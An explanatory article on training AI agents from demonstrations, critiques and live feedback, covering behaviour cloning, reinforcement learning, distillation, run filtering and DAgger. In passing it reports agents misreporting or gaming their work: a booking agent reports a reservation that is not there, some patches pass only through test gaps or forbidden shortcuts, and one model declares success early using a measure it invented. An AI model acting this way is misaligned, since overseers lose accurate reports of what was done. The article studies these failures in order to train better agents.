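# Training AI agents from demonstrations, critiques and live feedback

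## What an agent can learn from

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several turns. It calls a tool, reads the output, and repeats this until it submits a result or reaches a limit. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned language and general skills from huge amounts of text, then train it on the kind of task the agent will do. They can train it on good runs by people or stronger models, the agent's own failed runs with comments on them, and users' reactions after release. Training on any of these changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to input.

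### One run and four records of it

Suppose a program for exporting customer lists crashes whenever a customer has no phone number, and a developer gives the bug report to a coding agent. In turn 1 the agent searches the code for "export" and gets back three file names. In turn 2 it opens export.py and finds the line that crashes, a call to a shared function, format_phone, which raises an error when the number is missing. In turn 3 it edits format_phone to return an empty string when the number is missing. In turn 4 it runs the export test, which passes, and in turn 5 it submits the patch. But the sign-up page also calls format_phone and depends on that error to reject forms with a blank phone field, so the full test suite, which the agent never ran, now fails.

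Researchers call the full record of such a run a trajectory: the task, each action, and what the environment returned. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write it as a sequence, which for this run is (x, a₁, o₁, …, a₅, o₅), where x is the task, a is an action and o is an observation, the text that a tool sends back. The situation before turn 3 is everything up to that point, s₃ = (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂). The trajectory also includes the agent's closing message, but that message is weak evidence that the task was done. The AI company Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a booking agent may report a booking when the database holds no reservation.

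A policy is the model seen as a rule for choosing actions. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a map from the history to a probability distribution over actions. In s₃, the coding agent's policy might give probability 0.6 to editing format_phone, 0.1 to searching for other code that calls it, and 0.3 to everything else. The harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and history, partly determines what s₃ contains, so the same weights can behave quite differently in another harness.

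An experienced programmer doing the same job opens the same file, looks for other callers of format_phone, finds the sign-up page, puts a check for missing numbers into export.py instead, runs the whole test suite and submits. A demonstration is a trajectory used as an example to copy. This one shows a good action for every situation the programmer reached, but it doesn't show what to do after breaking format_phone, because the programmer never broke it. Researchers use the term covariate shift for this mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the trained agent reaches on its own.

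The record of the agent's own run can contain much less information. A verifier, a program such as a test suite that checks whether the agent completed the task, may return only an outcome reward, which is one number for the whole trajectory. Here it returns 0 for "failed", so all five turns get a 0, even though turns 1 and 2 were fine and turn 3 was not.

A reviewer could write a critique saying that turn 3 changed a function the sign-up page also uses, and that the agent should instead handle the missing number in export.py and run all the tests before submitting. The reviewer may be a person or a judge model, which is a language model that scores, labels or criticises another model's work. The critique identifies the mistake and suggests a fix, but it is not an action the agent could have taken in turn 3. Someone has to convert it into such an action, or into a score, before it can be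 used to update the agent's weights.

Live feedback is any training signal that comes from real use. Suppose nobody runs the full suite and the developer accepts the patch. The next morning, the developer undoes the edit and complains that people can now sign up without a phone number. Live feedback often looks like this, with an acceptance, an undone edit and a complaint that are all about one patch but aren't tied to a particular turn. If the developer hadn't noticed the problem with the sign-up page, the acceptance would be the only signal, and the run would look like a success.

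### The common objective

Training has to turn such records into higher probabilities for some actions and lower ones for others. Li and colleagues fit imitation, reinforcement learning and distillation into one formula. In each round, training looks for the model weights θ that maximise

E[ w(s, a) · log π(a | s) ] − λ Ω(θ)

where the situations s and the actions a each come from a stated source.

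- s is a situation, the whole history that the agent reads before it acts, and a is the action that training attaches to it as a label.
- π(a | s) is the probability of a in s under the weights θ. An action is a string of tokens (word fragments), so log π(a | s) is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities.
- w(s, a) is the weight of this one example, not to be confused with the weights of the model. A positive w pushes the probability of the action up, a negative w pushes it down, and 0 removes the example.
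- E is the expected value, the average over all pairs (s, a) that the two sources produce. With N recorded pairs it is the sum of w · log π divided by N.
- Ω(θ) is an optional penalty, typically for moving too far from an earlier version of the model, and λ sets its strength.

The logarithm gives more weight to improbable actions. Raising the probability of "search for other callers" from 0.1 to 0.2 gains as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. Copying a demonstration therefore changes the model most at turns where the expert did something the model would rarely have done.

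During an update, s, a and w are fixed, and only log π(a | s) changes with θ. This allows reinforcement learning to fit the formula. The goal of reinforcement learning is to maximise the expected reward, which in a single situation is the sum of π(a | s) · r(a) over all actions, where r(a) is the reward. Let ∇ denote the slope with respect to θ. The slope of that sum is the sum of r(a) · ∇π(a | s). Because ∇π = π · ∇log π, this equals the average of r(a) · ∇log π(a | s) over actions that the agent itself samples. Setting w = r(a) and holding it fixed gives the same slope.

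Every method can be described by three choices: whose situations the agent trains on, whose actions it learns from, and how much weight each example gets. In Li and colleagues' classification, the student is the model being trained, and the teacher is the expert or stronger model it learns from.

| Method | Whose situations | Whose actions | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Teacher's | Teacher's | 1 |
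| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning | Student's | Student's | Advantage: how much better the result was than the student's average |
| Distillation on the student's own runs | Student's | Student's | Log of the teacher's probability for the action minus log of the student's |

Behaviour cloning, also known as supervised fine-tuning on trajectories, trains the student to predict the actions in demonstrations, and every action counts the same.

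Suppose an agent trained with policy-gradient learning tries to fix the phone-number bug eight times, and two of its patches pass. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. The simplest version subtracts this average from each run's reward, so passing runs get a weight of +0.75 and failing runs get −0.25. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, normally also divides these weights by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is 0 and the model does not change.

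Distillation trains a student to match a teacher's output probabilities. It can use the student's own runs, with the teacher model grading each action. Suppose the student gives editing format_phone a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.05. The grade is log(0.05/0.6), about −2.5. If the student gives searching for other callers a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.7, the grade is about +1.9. The bad turn therefore gets its own grade, which the verifier's zero could not provide. However, the calculation needs the teacher's probabilities, and Li and colleagues point out that closed commercial models do not supply them.

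The choice of weight matters more than the table suggests. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one weighted loss from pretraining through reinforcement learning. Tokens in prompts and failed attempts get weight 0, and tokens in demonstrations get 1. Tokens in a successful attempt get 1 divided by the share of attempts that succeeded, which is 4 when two of eight pass. The six failed patches therefore add nothing to the loss, whereas the simple advantage makes their actions less likely. Li and colleagues do not claim that the methods in their table are identical, and the formula leaves out the cost of collecting the runs.

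Critiques and user reactions have no row of their own, so they have to enter through one of the three choices. A user's corrected patch can supply *a*, a complaint can lower *w*, and an agent that retries after seeing the critique can produce a better *a* for the original *s*.

Storing memories or editing prompts changes the text the model reads and leaves θ unchanged. The agent can use the experience immediately, but the text takes up room in a limited context window. Training takes more computation and can harm other skills, but its effects last without using any of that room. Training can also add to the gains from experience kept in context. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) raised a small agent's mean success across four environments from 28.8% to 49.4% by replaying its earlier attempts in context, and to 51.6% by adding reinforcement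 learning.

### On-policy and off-policy data

Trajectories are on-policy if the model being trained produced them, and off-policy if they came from any other source. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares the two in distillation, keeping the teacher, student and prompts the same and changing only the model that generates the trajectories.

Even answers from an older copy of the same model become off-policy as training goes on. *DeepSeekMath* compared two forms of rejection sampling, which means generating many answers and training only on those that pass a check. One form used answers from the starting model and the other used answers from the current model. Early in training, when the two models were still nearly the same, both forms did about equally well on two maths benchmarks. Later, training on the current model's answers gave clearly better results.

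*On-Policy Distillation*, by Thinking Machines, compares these training methods to ways of learning chess. A novice who watches a grandmaster sees excellent moves, but in positions that novices seldom reach. A novice who plays without a coach practises in the right positions but learns only the result of each game, not which move lost it. On-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own runs, is closer to having a coach grade each of the novice's moves. Thinking Machines cites results from the team behind the Qwen models on AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems. The student scored 55.0% after off-policy distillation. From there, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, whereas on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800.

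That gap is large, but it comes from maths problems, where the model writes a single answer. An agent takes a series of actions, and *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) divides its training data into two layers, the history before the current action and the opening tokens of the action itself. Either layer can come from the student or the teacher. The researchers trained three models in four environments, using a copy of the student with extra written guidance as the teacher. Student histories with teacher actions gave the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 settings. Fully on-policy data, in which both layers come from the student, came last in all 12. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 73.3% with the mixed pairing, 70.2% with teacher data throughout and 58.9% with student data throughout.

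This seems to happen because a half-written bad action leaves the teacher few good ways to continue. When Gao and colleagues kept the student's reasoning and half of its command, the share of appropriate continuations from the 8-billion-parameter teacher fell from 80.2% to 56.2%.

Li and colleagues found the opposite order for pure behaviour cloning and pure on-policy distillation. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with tests, their 8-billion-parameter student solved 23.4% of tasks after cloning and 26.2% after distillation. The studies are hard to compare directly, because Li and colleagues used a separate, larger model as the teacher and only 684 successful runs for cloning. Both groups got their best results by asking the teacher what to do in situations that the student had at least partly brought about, which is the idea behind DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm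 from 2011. It is therefore too coarse to say that on-policy training is better for agents.

### What each source assumes

Demonstrations supply an action for every turn, but they require expert time or a stronger model. Copying them assumes that the expert was right each time and that the student will meet similar situations. Pass-or-fail labels are easy to produce once a verifier exists, but they carry only one bit per run, and training on them assumes that the tests measure what the developer wants. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places critiques between the two, because they are more informative than a score and take less work to produce than a full demonstration. It also describes them as plentiful, since users, annotators and automated judges write them all the time. Training on critiques assumes that the critic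 is right and that the agent will still do better without a critique, since most users want a good result on the first try. User reactions are a by-product of use and concern people's real tasks. Learning from them assumes that the user noticed the fault and that an accepted patch was a good one.

None of the methods in the table checks these assumptions. *DeepSeekMath* raised the problem in 2024, noting that the algorithms rely fully on the reward signal. Its example was the PRM800K dataset, in which about 20% of the labels were wrong even though trained annotators had carefully marked the steps of the mathematical solutions.

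## Collecting and filtering demonstrations

Behaviour cloning is usually the first training an agent gets on the kind of task it will do. A developer chooses tasks and a demonstrator, records the demonstrator's runs, discards the bad ones, and fine-tunes the agent on the rest. Developers usually keep only the runs that passed. This assumes that a passing run is a good run, that the agent can learn nothing from a failed run, and that the remaining runs still resemble the work the agent will do.

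### From tasks to trained weights

A task needs an instruction, an environment to work in and preferably a verifier. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to double a dataset of 17,558 environments, each with one task and one solution. A 27-billion-parameter student trained on the original data scored 53.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Adding new environments raised the score to 56.0%, while adding a second task to each environment raised it to 53.8% and adding a second solution to each task raised it to 53.9%. Scores varied by about three points between repeated evaluations, so the ranking is plausible but not certain.

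Tasks must also require the skill the developer wants to teach. *Iris* (2026), which presents a pair of web-search agents, kept only questions that a reference model got wrong from memory but right when given the supporting evidence. These results suggest that the question needs a search and that the search can succeed.

Most recent datasets use a stronger model as the demonstrator, because recording tens of thousands of human runs would be very expensive. The best model isn't necessarily the best teacher. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest benchmark scores of the candidate teachers, yet models trained on its demonstrations did worst, scoring about 5 points below those trained on GLM 4.7's on Terminal-Bench 2.0. This may be because records of a closed model's runs can omit most of its reasoning, leaving the student to train on actions without the reasons for them,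 but the comparison didn't test this.

The demonstrator should work in the harness that the student will use, and the student should train on exactly the text it will later read. Otherwise the student may learn to act on information it won't have. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) replayed each run they kept through the software they planned to deploy, so that the histories in the training data were compressed as they would be in real use. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), the teacher had a memory that the student, a robot planner, lacked. Removing the turns that relied on this memory from the training data raised the student's success rate from 18.1% to 55.2%. Rewriting those turns instead, and keeping the rewrites that a judge model accepted, raised it to 64.6%. Rewriting also left more turns to train on, but at a similar number of training steps it still gave a higher success rate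 than removal, 60.2% compared with 55.2%.

The next step is rejection sampling, which makes one or more attempts at each task and keeps those that pass a verifier. A weak verifier lets bad attempts through, so *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) requires the final program to give the right results on inputs that the agent never saw. *Iris* adds several filters that need less compute. One detects loops by compressing the text, since repetitive text shrinks far more than ordinary prose. Others remove exact duplicates and runs with too few tool calls. A judge model then marks individual poor turns, up to 10% of the agent's turns in any run.

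The fine-tuning loss is the objective from the previous section with a switch for each turn. *Iris* uses this form, written here for N runs in which run i has Tᵢ turns:

L(θ) = − (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ · log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

- aᵢₜ is everything the demonstrator wrote in turn t of run i, both the reasoning and the tool call.
- sᵢₜ is the history before that turn, including all earlier tool output.
- mᵢₜ is 1 if the student should copy the turn and 0 if it should not.

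Tool output appears in s but never in a, so the student receives it as input but isn't trained to generate it. Developers call this masking environment text. An agent never has to produce a test log, so training it to predict one would waste effort and might encourage it to invent results.

The switch also helps when a demonstration contains a mistake. If the programmer who fixed the phone-number bug had made a mistake along the way, setting m to 0 for that turn would keep the mistake in the history, and the student could still learn from the correction that followed.

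Fine-tuning then adjusts θ to lower L. Wu and colleagues trained their student model on about 32,000 runs, going through the set twice, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 46.2% to 58.1%.

### Passing runs differ in quality

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined coding runs from eight models on SWE-bench Verified. For each of 47 tasks, the researchers merged several passing runs into a tree of known solutions, then scored every run against a tree built from the others. The score depends on how much of a known solution the run covers and whether it moves in order from exploring to editing to testing. Of 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) scored low enough for the researchers to call them lucky passes.

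About a third of the lucky passes reached a working patch by trying one edit after another. Another third were incomplete fixes that passed because the tests had gaps. The patch to format_phone would have been one of these if nobody had written a test for the sign-up page. A further 15.6% were short runs that never checked their work. Another 12.3% were unusual but valid solutions, so the label is too harsh for them. The cut-off comes from a small pilot study, so the overall rate of 10.7% is rough. The differences between models are probably more useful to someone choosing a demonstrator. Only 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's passing runs were lucky, compared with 18.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

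Whether such differences matter for training is a separate question, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, took up with 155,144 passing runs from a single teacher. They ranked the runs with a Trajectory Quality Score, a weighted average of seven measures that a program can compute from the log without seeing the final patch. The largest weight, 0.30, goes to whether the tool output becomes less varied at some point in the run, which suggests that the agent is closing in on the relevant code. The next largest, 0.25, goes to whether each action matches the intention stated just before it. The other five measures reward:

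- a shrinking set of files
- varied use of tools
- a first real edit between 20% and 50% of the way through
- a change of approach after an error
- the absence of obvious faults such as repeated commands.

In one pair of passing runs on the same bug, the high-scoring run took 36 steps and the low-scoring one took 73, many of them spent interrupting and killing stuck processes.

The researchers then fine-tuned the same 30-billion-parameter model on different sets of 1,024 passing runs and tested each version on SWE-bench Verified.

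| Training runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.4% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Lowest scores | 21.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Highest scores | 27.6% |
| Highest scores, lengths matched to the random set | 27.0% |
| Chosen by GPT-4o as judge | 28.4% |

Training on random passing runs barely helped, and training on the lowest-scoring ones made the model worse. The gap between the highest-scoring and random sets is 14 tasks out of 500, and each result comes from a single training run, so a repeat could well shrink it. The 29-task gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring sets is harder to attribute to chance. When the researchers left out the measure of whether actions match stated intentions, training on the selected runs gave only 23.0%, worse than choosing runs at random. That measure may be unusually important, but noise could explain much of the drop.

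The runs GPT-4o chose were slightly better than those chosen by score, but judge models also make errors and cost more. Li, Liu and colleagues estimate that judging the 38,382 runs short enough to use costs about $2,750 with GPT-4o, while scoring all 258,134 runs takes about three hours on one processor core.

Filtering on behaviour can also beat filtering on outcome. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) trained agents to fine-tune other models and tested them in 12 settings. Training on runs selected for good behaviour gave an overall score of 30.66, compared with 26.13 for runs selected by outcome. The outcome filter improved results in eight settings and the behaviour filter in seven. But in two settings the agent trained with the outcome filter never completed a successful training run, so most of the behaviour filter's advantage may come from avoiding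 complete failures.

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, went further and left the outcome out of the decision. Their judge model read each run without being told whether it passed, and applied three criteria:

- **Validity.** The record is coherent, and the agent did not rely on leaked answers or forbidden shortcuts, which can occur in runs that pass.
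- **Progress based on evidence.** The agent used file contents, error messages and test results to decide what to do, and changed its mind when they contradicted it.
- **Training value.** The turns build on each other. Waiting, polling and mechanical repetition earn no credit, however long the run.

Two runs were collected on each of 1,535 tasks, and 2,852 of the 3,070 were kept. On a sample of 100 tasks, the teacher passed only 50% of the time. If that rate holds for the full set, more than 1,300 of the kept runs had failed.

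Training on this set raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 41.6% to 55.8%. Wu and colleagues reached 52.8% with the same starting model and more than ten times as many runs, after filtering with verifiers. The two projects also used different tasks and teachers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter. Still, the model improved substantially even though its training set probably contained many failures.

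### When failed runs are worth keeping

Wu and colleagues tested whether filtering helps by training one model on all of a teacher's runs and another on only the runs that passed. On tasks within a single project, the model trained on passing runs scored 56.4% and the model trained on all runs scored 56.0%. On harder tasks, which required reading one project to change another, they scored 55.4% and 53.2% respectively.

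The teacher passed 72.3% of the single-project tasks and 49.2% of the two-project tasks. Failures made up about 28% of the unfiltered single-project set and about half of the unfiltered two-project set, so filtering may have mattered more on the harder tasks because it removed more failures. The 2.2-point gap is also no larger than the usual spread between evaluations. The saving in computation is more certain, since the filtered two-project set had 3,500 runs instead of 7,100 and the model trained on it did at least as well.

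Studies disagree on whether filtering out failed runs helps. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter student on runs of a set of synthetic tasks. The student scored 12.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when trained on all runs, 6.74% when trained on finished runs only, and 5.06% when trained on successful runs only. Keeping only successful runs discarded more than half the data, so the smaller dataset could explain much of the drop in score.

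*Terminal-World* (2026) tried to separate the effect of filtering from that of dataset size. It found that removing failed runs hurt performance more than shrinking the dataset did, perhaps because the failures covered harder tasks and contained more attempts at recovery. In *SERA* (2026), strict verification, lenient verification and no verification gave similar results at every dataset size. Contrary to *Terminal-World*, *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains agents to do machine-learning research, found that a small, strictly selected set beat larger and noisier ones.

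Strict selection of runs can help even small students. *ML-AutoResearch* reported gains from it with a model half the size of the 8-billion-parameter students. The results for those larger students are consistent with the view that weak students learn basic tool use from any run, while strong students benefit only from good ones. Developers probably have to compare strict and looser selection on their own tasks, using the same number of runs for each.

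Failed runs are hard to filter partly because they are rarely bad throughout. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks, looking for the decisive error in each. In half of the runs, the agent had made that error by step 7. The typical run could no longer be rescued by about step 12, but showed no outward sign of trouble until about step 16. Dropping such a run loses several sensible opening steps, while keeping it also trains the student on a long stretch of confident work based on a mistake.

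Masking turns suits this problem better than sorting whole runs, if someone can find the error. Zhao and colleagues needed two human annotators for each failed run, even with a draft from a language model.

Successful demonstrations can also need trimming. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a teacher takes over partway through a student's run. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, dropping everything after the teacher's fifth step removed only 2.2% of the training text but raised accuracy by 1.4 points. The researchers suspect that long continuations often come from a teacher that struggled before it succeeded.

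### Filtering by success favours easy tasks

Filtering changes the mix of tasks even if the verifier is perfect. If the demonstrator attempts a task n times and passes with probability p, an average of n · p runs pass. With equal numbers of attempts, a task with a 90% pass rate therefore supplies nine times as many examples on average as one with a 10% pass rate. In Wu and colleagues' data, the harder two-project tasks made up about 17% of these two sets of runs before filtering and 12% afterwards.

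Keeping at most one run per task reduces the imbalance. If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance of at least one pass in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With four attempts, this is 34% for the hard task and almost 100% for the easy one, so the ratio falls from nine to about three. *Iris* corrects the imbalance further in its later rounds of training, when the student learns from its own successes, by taking one run per question and only from questions that the current model solves at most half the time.

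Such corrections don't help with tasks that the demonstrator never solves. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. All the agents failed on 55 of the tasks, 12 of which needed changes to ten lines or fewer in one file. The best agent found the right file for all 12, but in ten cases it misjudged where the fix belonged or how much it should cover, often fixing a symptom rather than the cause. A training set built from these agents' successes would contain no correct solutions to those tasks, and inspecting the set would not reveal the gap.

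The same study shows how task difficulty can mislead someone who filters by length. Hard tasks take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds, and agents fail more often on them, which makes short runs look like good ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) had reported that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark, and Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern for each of their 19 agents.

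When the researchers compared runs on the same task, the pattern reversed and successful runs were longer than failed ones. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not.

The reversal doesn't prove that extra steps cause success, because the runs on each task came from different agents, and better agents may simply be more thorough. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (rank correlation 0.68), as did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing (0.50). Still, a developer who prefers short runs will mostly be choosing easy tasks and may discard careful work on hard ones. Training results also give little reason to prefer short runs. Li, Liu and colleagues found that training on the shortest runs worked no better than training on random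 ones, and in *OpenThoughts-Agent* a filter that required a minimum number of turns beat the two alternatives on all three benchmarks.

Limits on text length can unintentionally cause the same bias. Li, Liu and colleagues used only runs of up to 32,768 tokens. This limit and two minor conditions left about a quarter of their 155,144 passing runs, and they acknowledge that the excluded runs may contain useful recoveries. Truncating long runs instead of excluding them can make training less effective. About 35% of the runs in *ML-AutoResearch* exceeded the same limit, and training on complete runs alone worked better than adding truncated ones.

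### Demonstrations that hide the work

A recorded run can pass and score well but leave out the knowledge that made it succeed. For example, a programmer who already knows that the sign-up page uses format_phone will go straight to the right edit in export.py. A student that copies the recording learns to make the edit without looking for other callers, which will lead to mistakes in a codebase it doesn't know.

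A demonstration can also leave out the work it is meant to show if the environment includes tools that do that work. Zou and colleagues built a task in which an agent had to calibrate data from a radio telescope. The agent passed by calling fitting routines that came with the supplied software. The researchers removed these routines and gave the task to a new agent, which had to write its own fitting method and revise it when the errors were too high. This agent also passed, but only its run showed how to do a calibration.

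Demonstrations of recovery are scarce for a different reason. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that filtering by success can remove failed installations, version conflicts and abandoned repairs, which are where an agent has to diagnose a problem. Developers can keep some of these examples by filtering at a finer level. Wu and colleagues built sessions in which a simulated user makes several requests in a row. They cut any failed rounds from the end of a session but kept failures that the agent went on to fix. Of the 3,079 sessions they kept, 69.6% contain a failure followed by a repair.

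### What the trained agent picks up

The loss adds up over all unmasked turns, helpful or not, so the 73-step run described earlier contributes about twice as many turns as the 36-step run on the same bug. Unless the developer adjusts for length, meandering runs have more influence on training.

A student can copy bad habits from demonstrations that outweigh anything useful in the data. Wu and colleagues trained a student on 35,800 old runs from public collections, converted to the student's own tool format. Its average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell from 47.0% to 36.7%. Training instead on the same number of new runs, in which a strong teacher solved the same tasks in rebuilt environments, raised the score to 52.1%. Neither set had been filtered with a verifier, so the difference came from how the work was done and how good the results were.

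Agents also learn slow, repetitive behavior from demonstrations. In tests by Li, Liu and colleagues, the agent trained on the highest-scoring runs took 51 steps on average, compared with 58 for the agent trained on random runs and 63 for the one trained on the lowest-scoring runs. The agent trained on the lowest-scoring runs also showed slightly more faults such as repeated commands.

Copying passing runs in which the agent never checked its work teaches an agent to submit without testing, which is a plausible source of premature claims of success. Direct evidence for this is limited. In one of Zou and colleagues' case studies, a model had 12 hours to combine several 3D scans into one scene. Before training, it stopped after 12 minutes and declared the result excellent, based on a measure it had made up. After training on long runs, it noticed that a similar measure was misleading and kept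 working, and it scored 77.7 on the hidden test, up from 48.0. This is one of a handful of cases the researchers picked out, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

Good habits do not carry over as reliably. One part of the Trajectory Quality Score measures whether an agent switches to a different tool or different files after an error, with 0 meaning that it repeats itself exactly. The highest-scoring demonstrations averaged 0.83 on this part, but the agent trained on them averaged 0.19, below the 0.27 of the agent trained on random runs. One likely explanation is covariate shift. The demonstrations show how the teacher recovered from its own mistakes, but the student makes different ones and would need corrections to its own runs to learn to recover from them.

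## Correcting mistakes that demonstrations do not cover

How much covariate shift matters depends on whether one mistake leads to others.

### How one mistake becomes many

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of choosing a bad action in each turn, and a run lasts 50 turns. If the agent recovers at once from any mistake, an average run has 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 bad turns. If instead the first mistake takes the agent into situations it can't handle, every later turn goes wrong too. The chance that turn t is bad is then 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which adds up to an average of about 11 bad turns over the run. Doubling the run to 100 turns doubles the average to 1 if the agent recovers, but more than triples it, to about 37, if it doesn't.

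Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general version of this. Let ε be the probability that the student picks a different action from the expert in the situations the expert reaches. Let T be the number of turns, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a run. Then

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of turns that a mistake can spoil. For the 50-turn agent, the bound allows up to 25 extra bad turns. This is a worst case, but in some problems the number of extra bad turns does grow with the square of T.

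Real agents usually fall somewhere between instant recovery and complete failure, and their error rate isn't constant. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, a task that needs no planning. Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. When the researchers put wrong totals into the history, the models made more new mistakes. Models that reason in writing before answering were largely unaffected by earlier errors, so the problem may be milder for many current agents than for the models in which it was first seen.

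### Whether more demonstrations are enough

Foster, Block and Misra objected in 2024 that behaviour cloning doesn't have to suffer from this growth. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result. Suppose each run gets a score between 0 and 1, and the student trains on n expert runs with the usual logarithmic loss. Let |Π| be the number of policies the student could represent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the student's expected score is below the expert's by at most

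√(2 log(|Π|/δ) / n)

The number of turns doesn't appear in this formula. The result requires that the student can represent the expert's policy and that |Π| doesn't grow quickly with T. Using the same weights in every turn helps limit that growth.

The two results are compatible. Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per turn as given, whereas the later result is about how closely a student can match whole runs after seeing n of them. Longer demonstrations also contain more turns to learn from, which can make up for the extra chances to make a mistake.

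Small agents may not meet the condition that the student can represent the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when this condition fails, error can again grow with the length of the task. One of their examples is distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student. They also prove that no method that adds up a loss over individual steps can fully avoid this growth, even if it consults the expert during training. Data from situations the student itself reaches can therefore help, but it can't make up for a student that is too small to do what the expert does.

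Measurements on coding agents suggest that cloned students drift from the expert. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, represented the histories of student and expert runs as vectors and measured the distance between the two groups at each turn. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising, even though the students had trained on the same expert's runs.

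In *Revisiting DAgger*, Li, Qiang and colleagues compared the action probabilities of student and teacher in situations the student had reached. During behaviour cloning, the gap between them first fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training on the same demonstrations continued.

### DAgger step by step

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the missing examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced it and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. It works like this:

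1. Record some expert runs and train a first student on them.
2. Let the current student work on tasks. Optionally, let the expert take each turn with probability β, so that a weak student gets past its first mistake.
3. For every situation the run reached, ask the expert what it would do there, and record that action as the label even if the student did something else.
4. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds and train the next student on the whole collection.
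5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the student that does best on validation tasks.

In the phone-number example, the student edits format_phone in turn 3 and the run continues from that edit. For the situation before the edit, the expert's label is to search for other callers. The situation after the edit is more useful, because the shared function is now broken and no demonstration covers that. The expert's label there would be to restore the function and fix export.py instead. In the common objective, the situations come from the student, the actions come from the expert, and every weight is 1.

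With enough rounds, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell prove, at least one of the students satisfies

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 3, a 50-turn agent with a 1% error rate has an extra cost of about 3 × 50 × 0.01 = 1.5, plus the constant, compared with the 25 allowed by the earlier bound.

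This advantage depends on mistakes being reversible. A coding agent can restore a file, but it can't take back an email. If one action can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than behaviour cloning's. ε_N may also be larger than the old ε, since the right action is often harder to learn in a half-broken codebase than in a clean one.

### Letting the expert finish the run

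DAgger never carries out most of the expert's suggestions, so a verifier can't check whether they would have led to a working patch. Lauffer and colleagues address this with on-policy expert corrections. The student starts a task, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the expert takes over and works until the end. The software only converts the earlier turns to the expert's usual format. It doesn't tell the expert that another model wrote them.

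The researchers keep a run only if the expert took over before the student finished and the final patch passes the tests. The student then trains on the expert's turns alone. Its own turns stay in the history, but m is set to 0 for them in the loss from the previous section. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert took over, found it, then wrote and tested a patch. From this run, the student can learn how to continue after 29 wasted turns, a situation that the expert's own demonstrations would hardly ever contain.

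On SWE-bench Verified, the method improved on ordinary behaviour cloning by a relative 14% with a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger student solved 39.0% of tasks after training on a mix of 961 corrected runs and 961 full demonstrations. That was 23 more tasks than it solved after training on 2,000 demonstrations, and even with 3,000 demonstrations it solved only 36.0%. Mixing the two kinds of data worked better than using either alone, perhaps because the student still needs examples of starting a task well.

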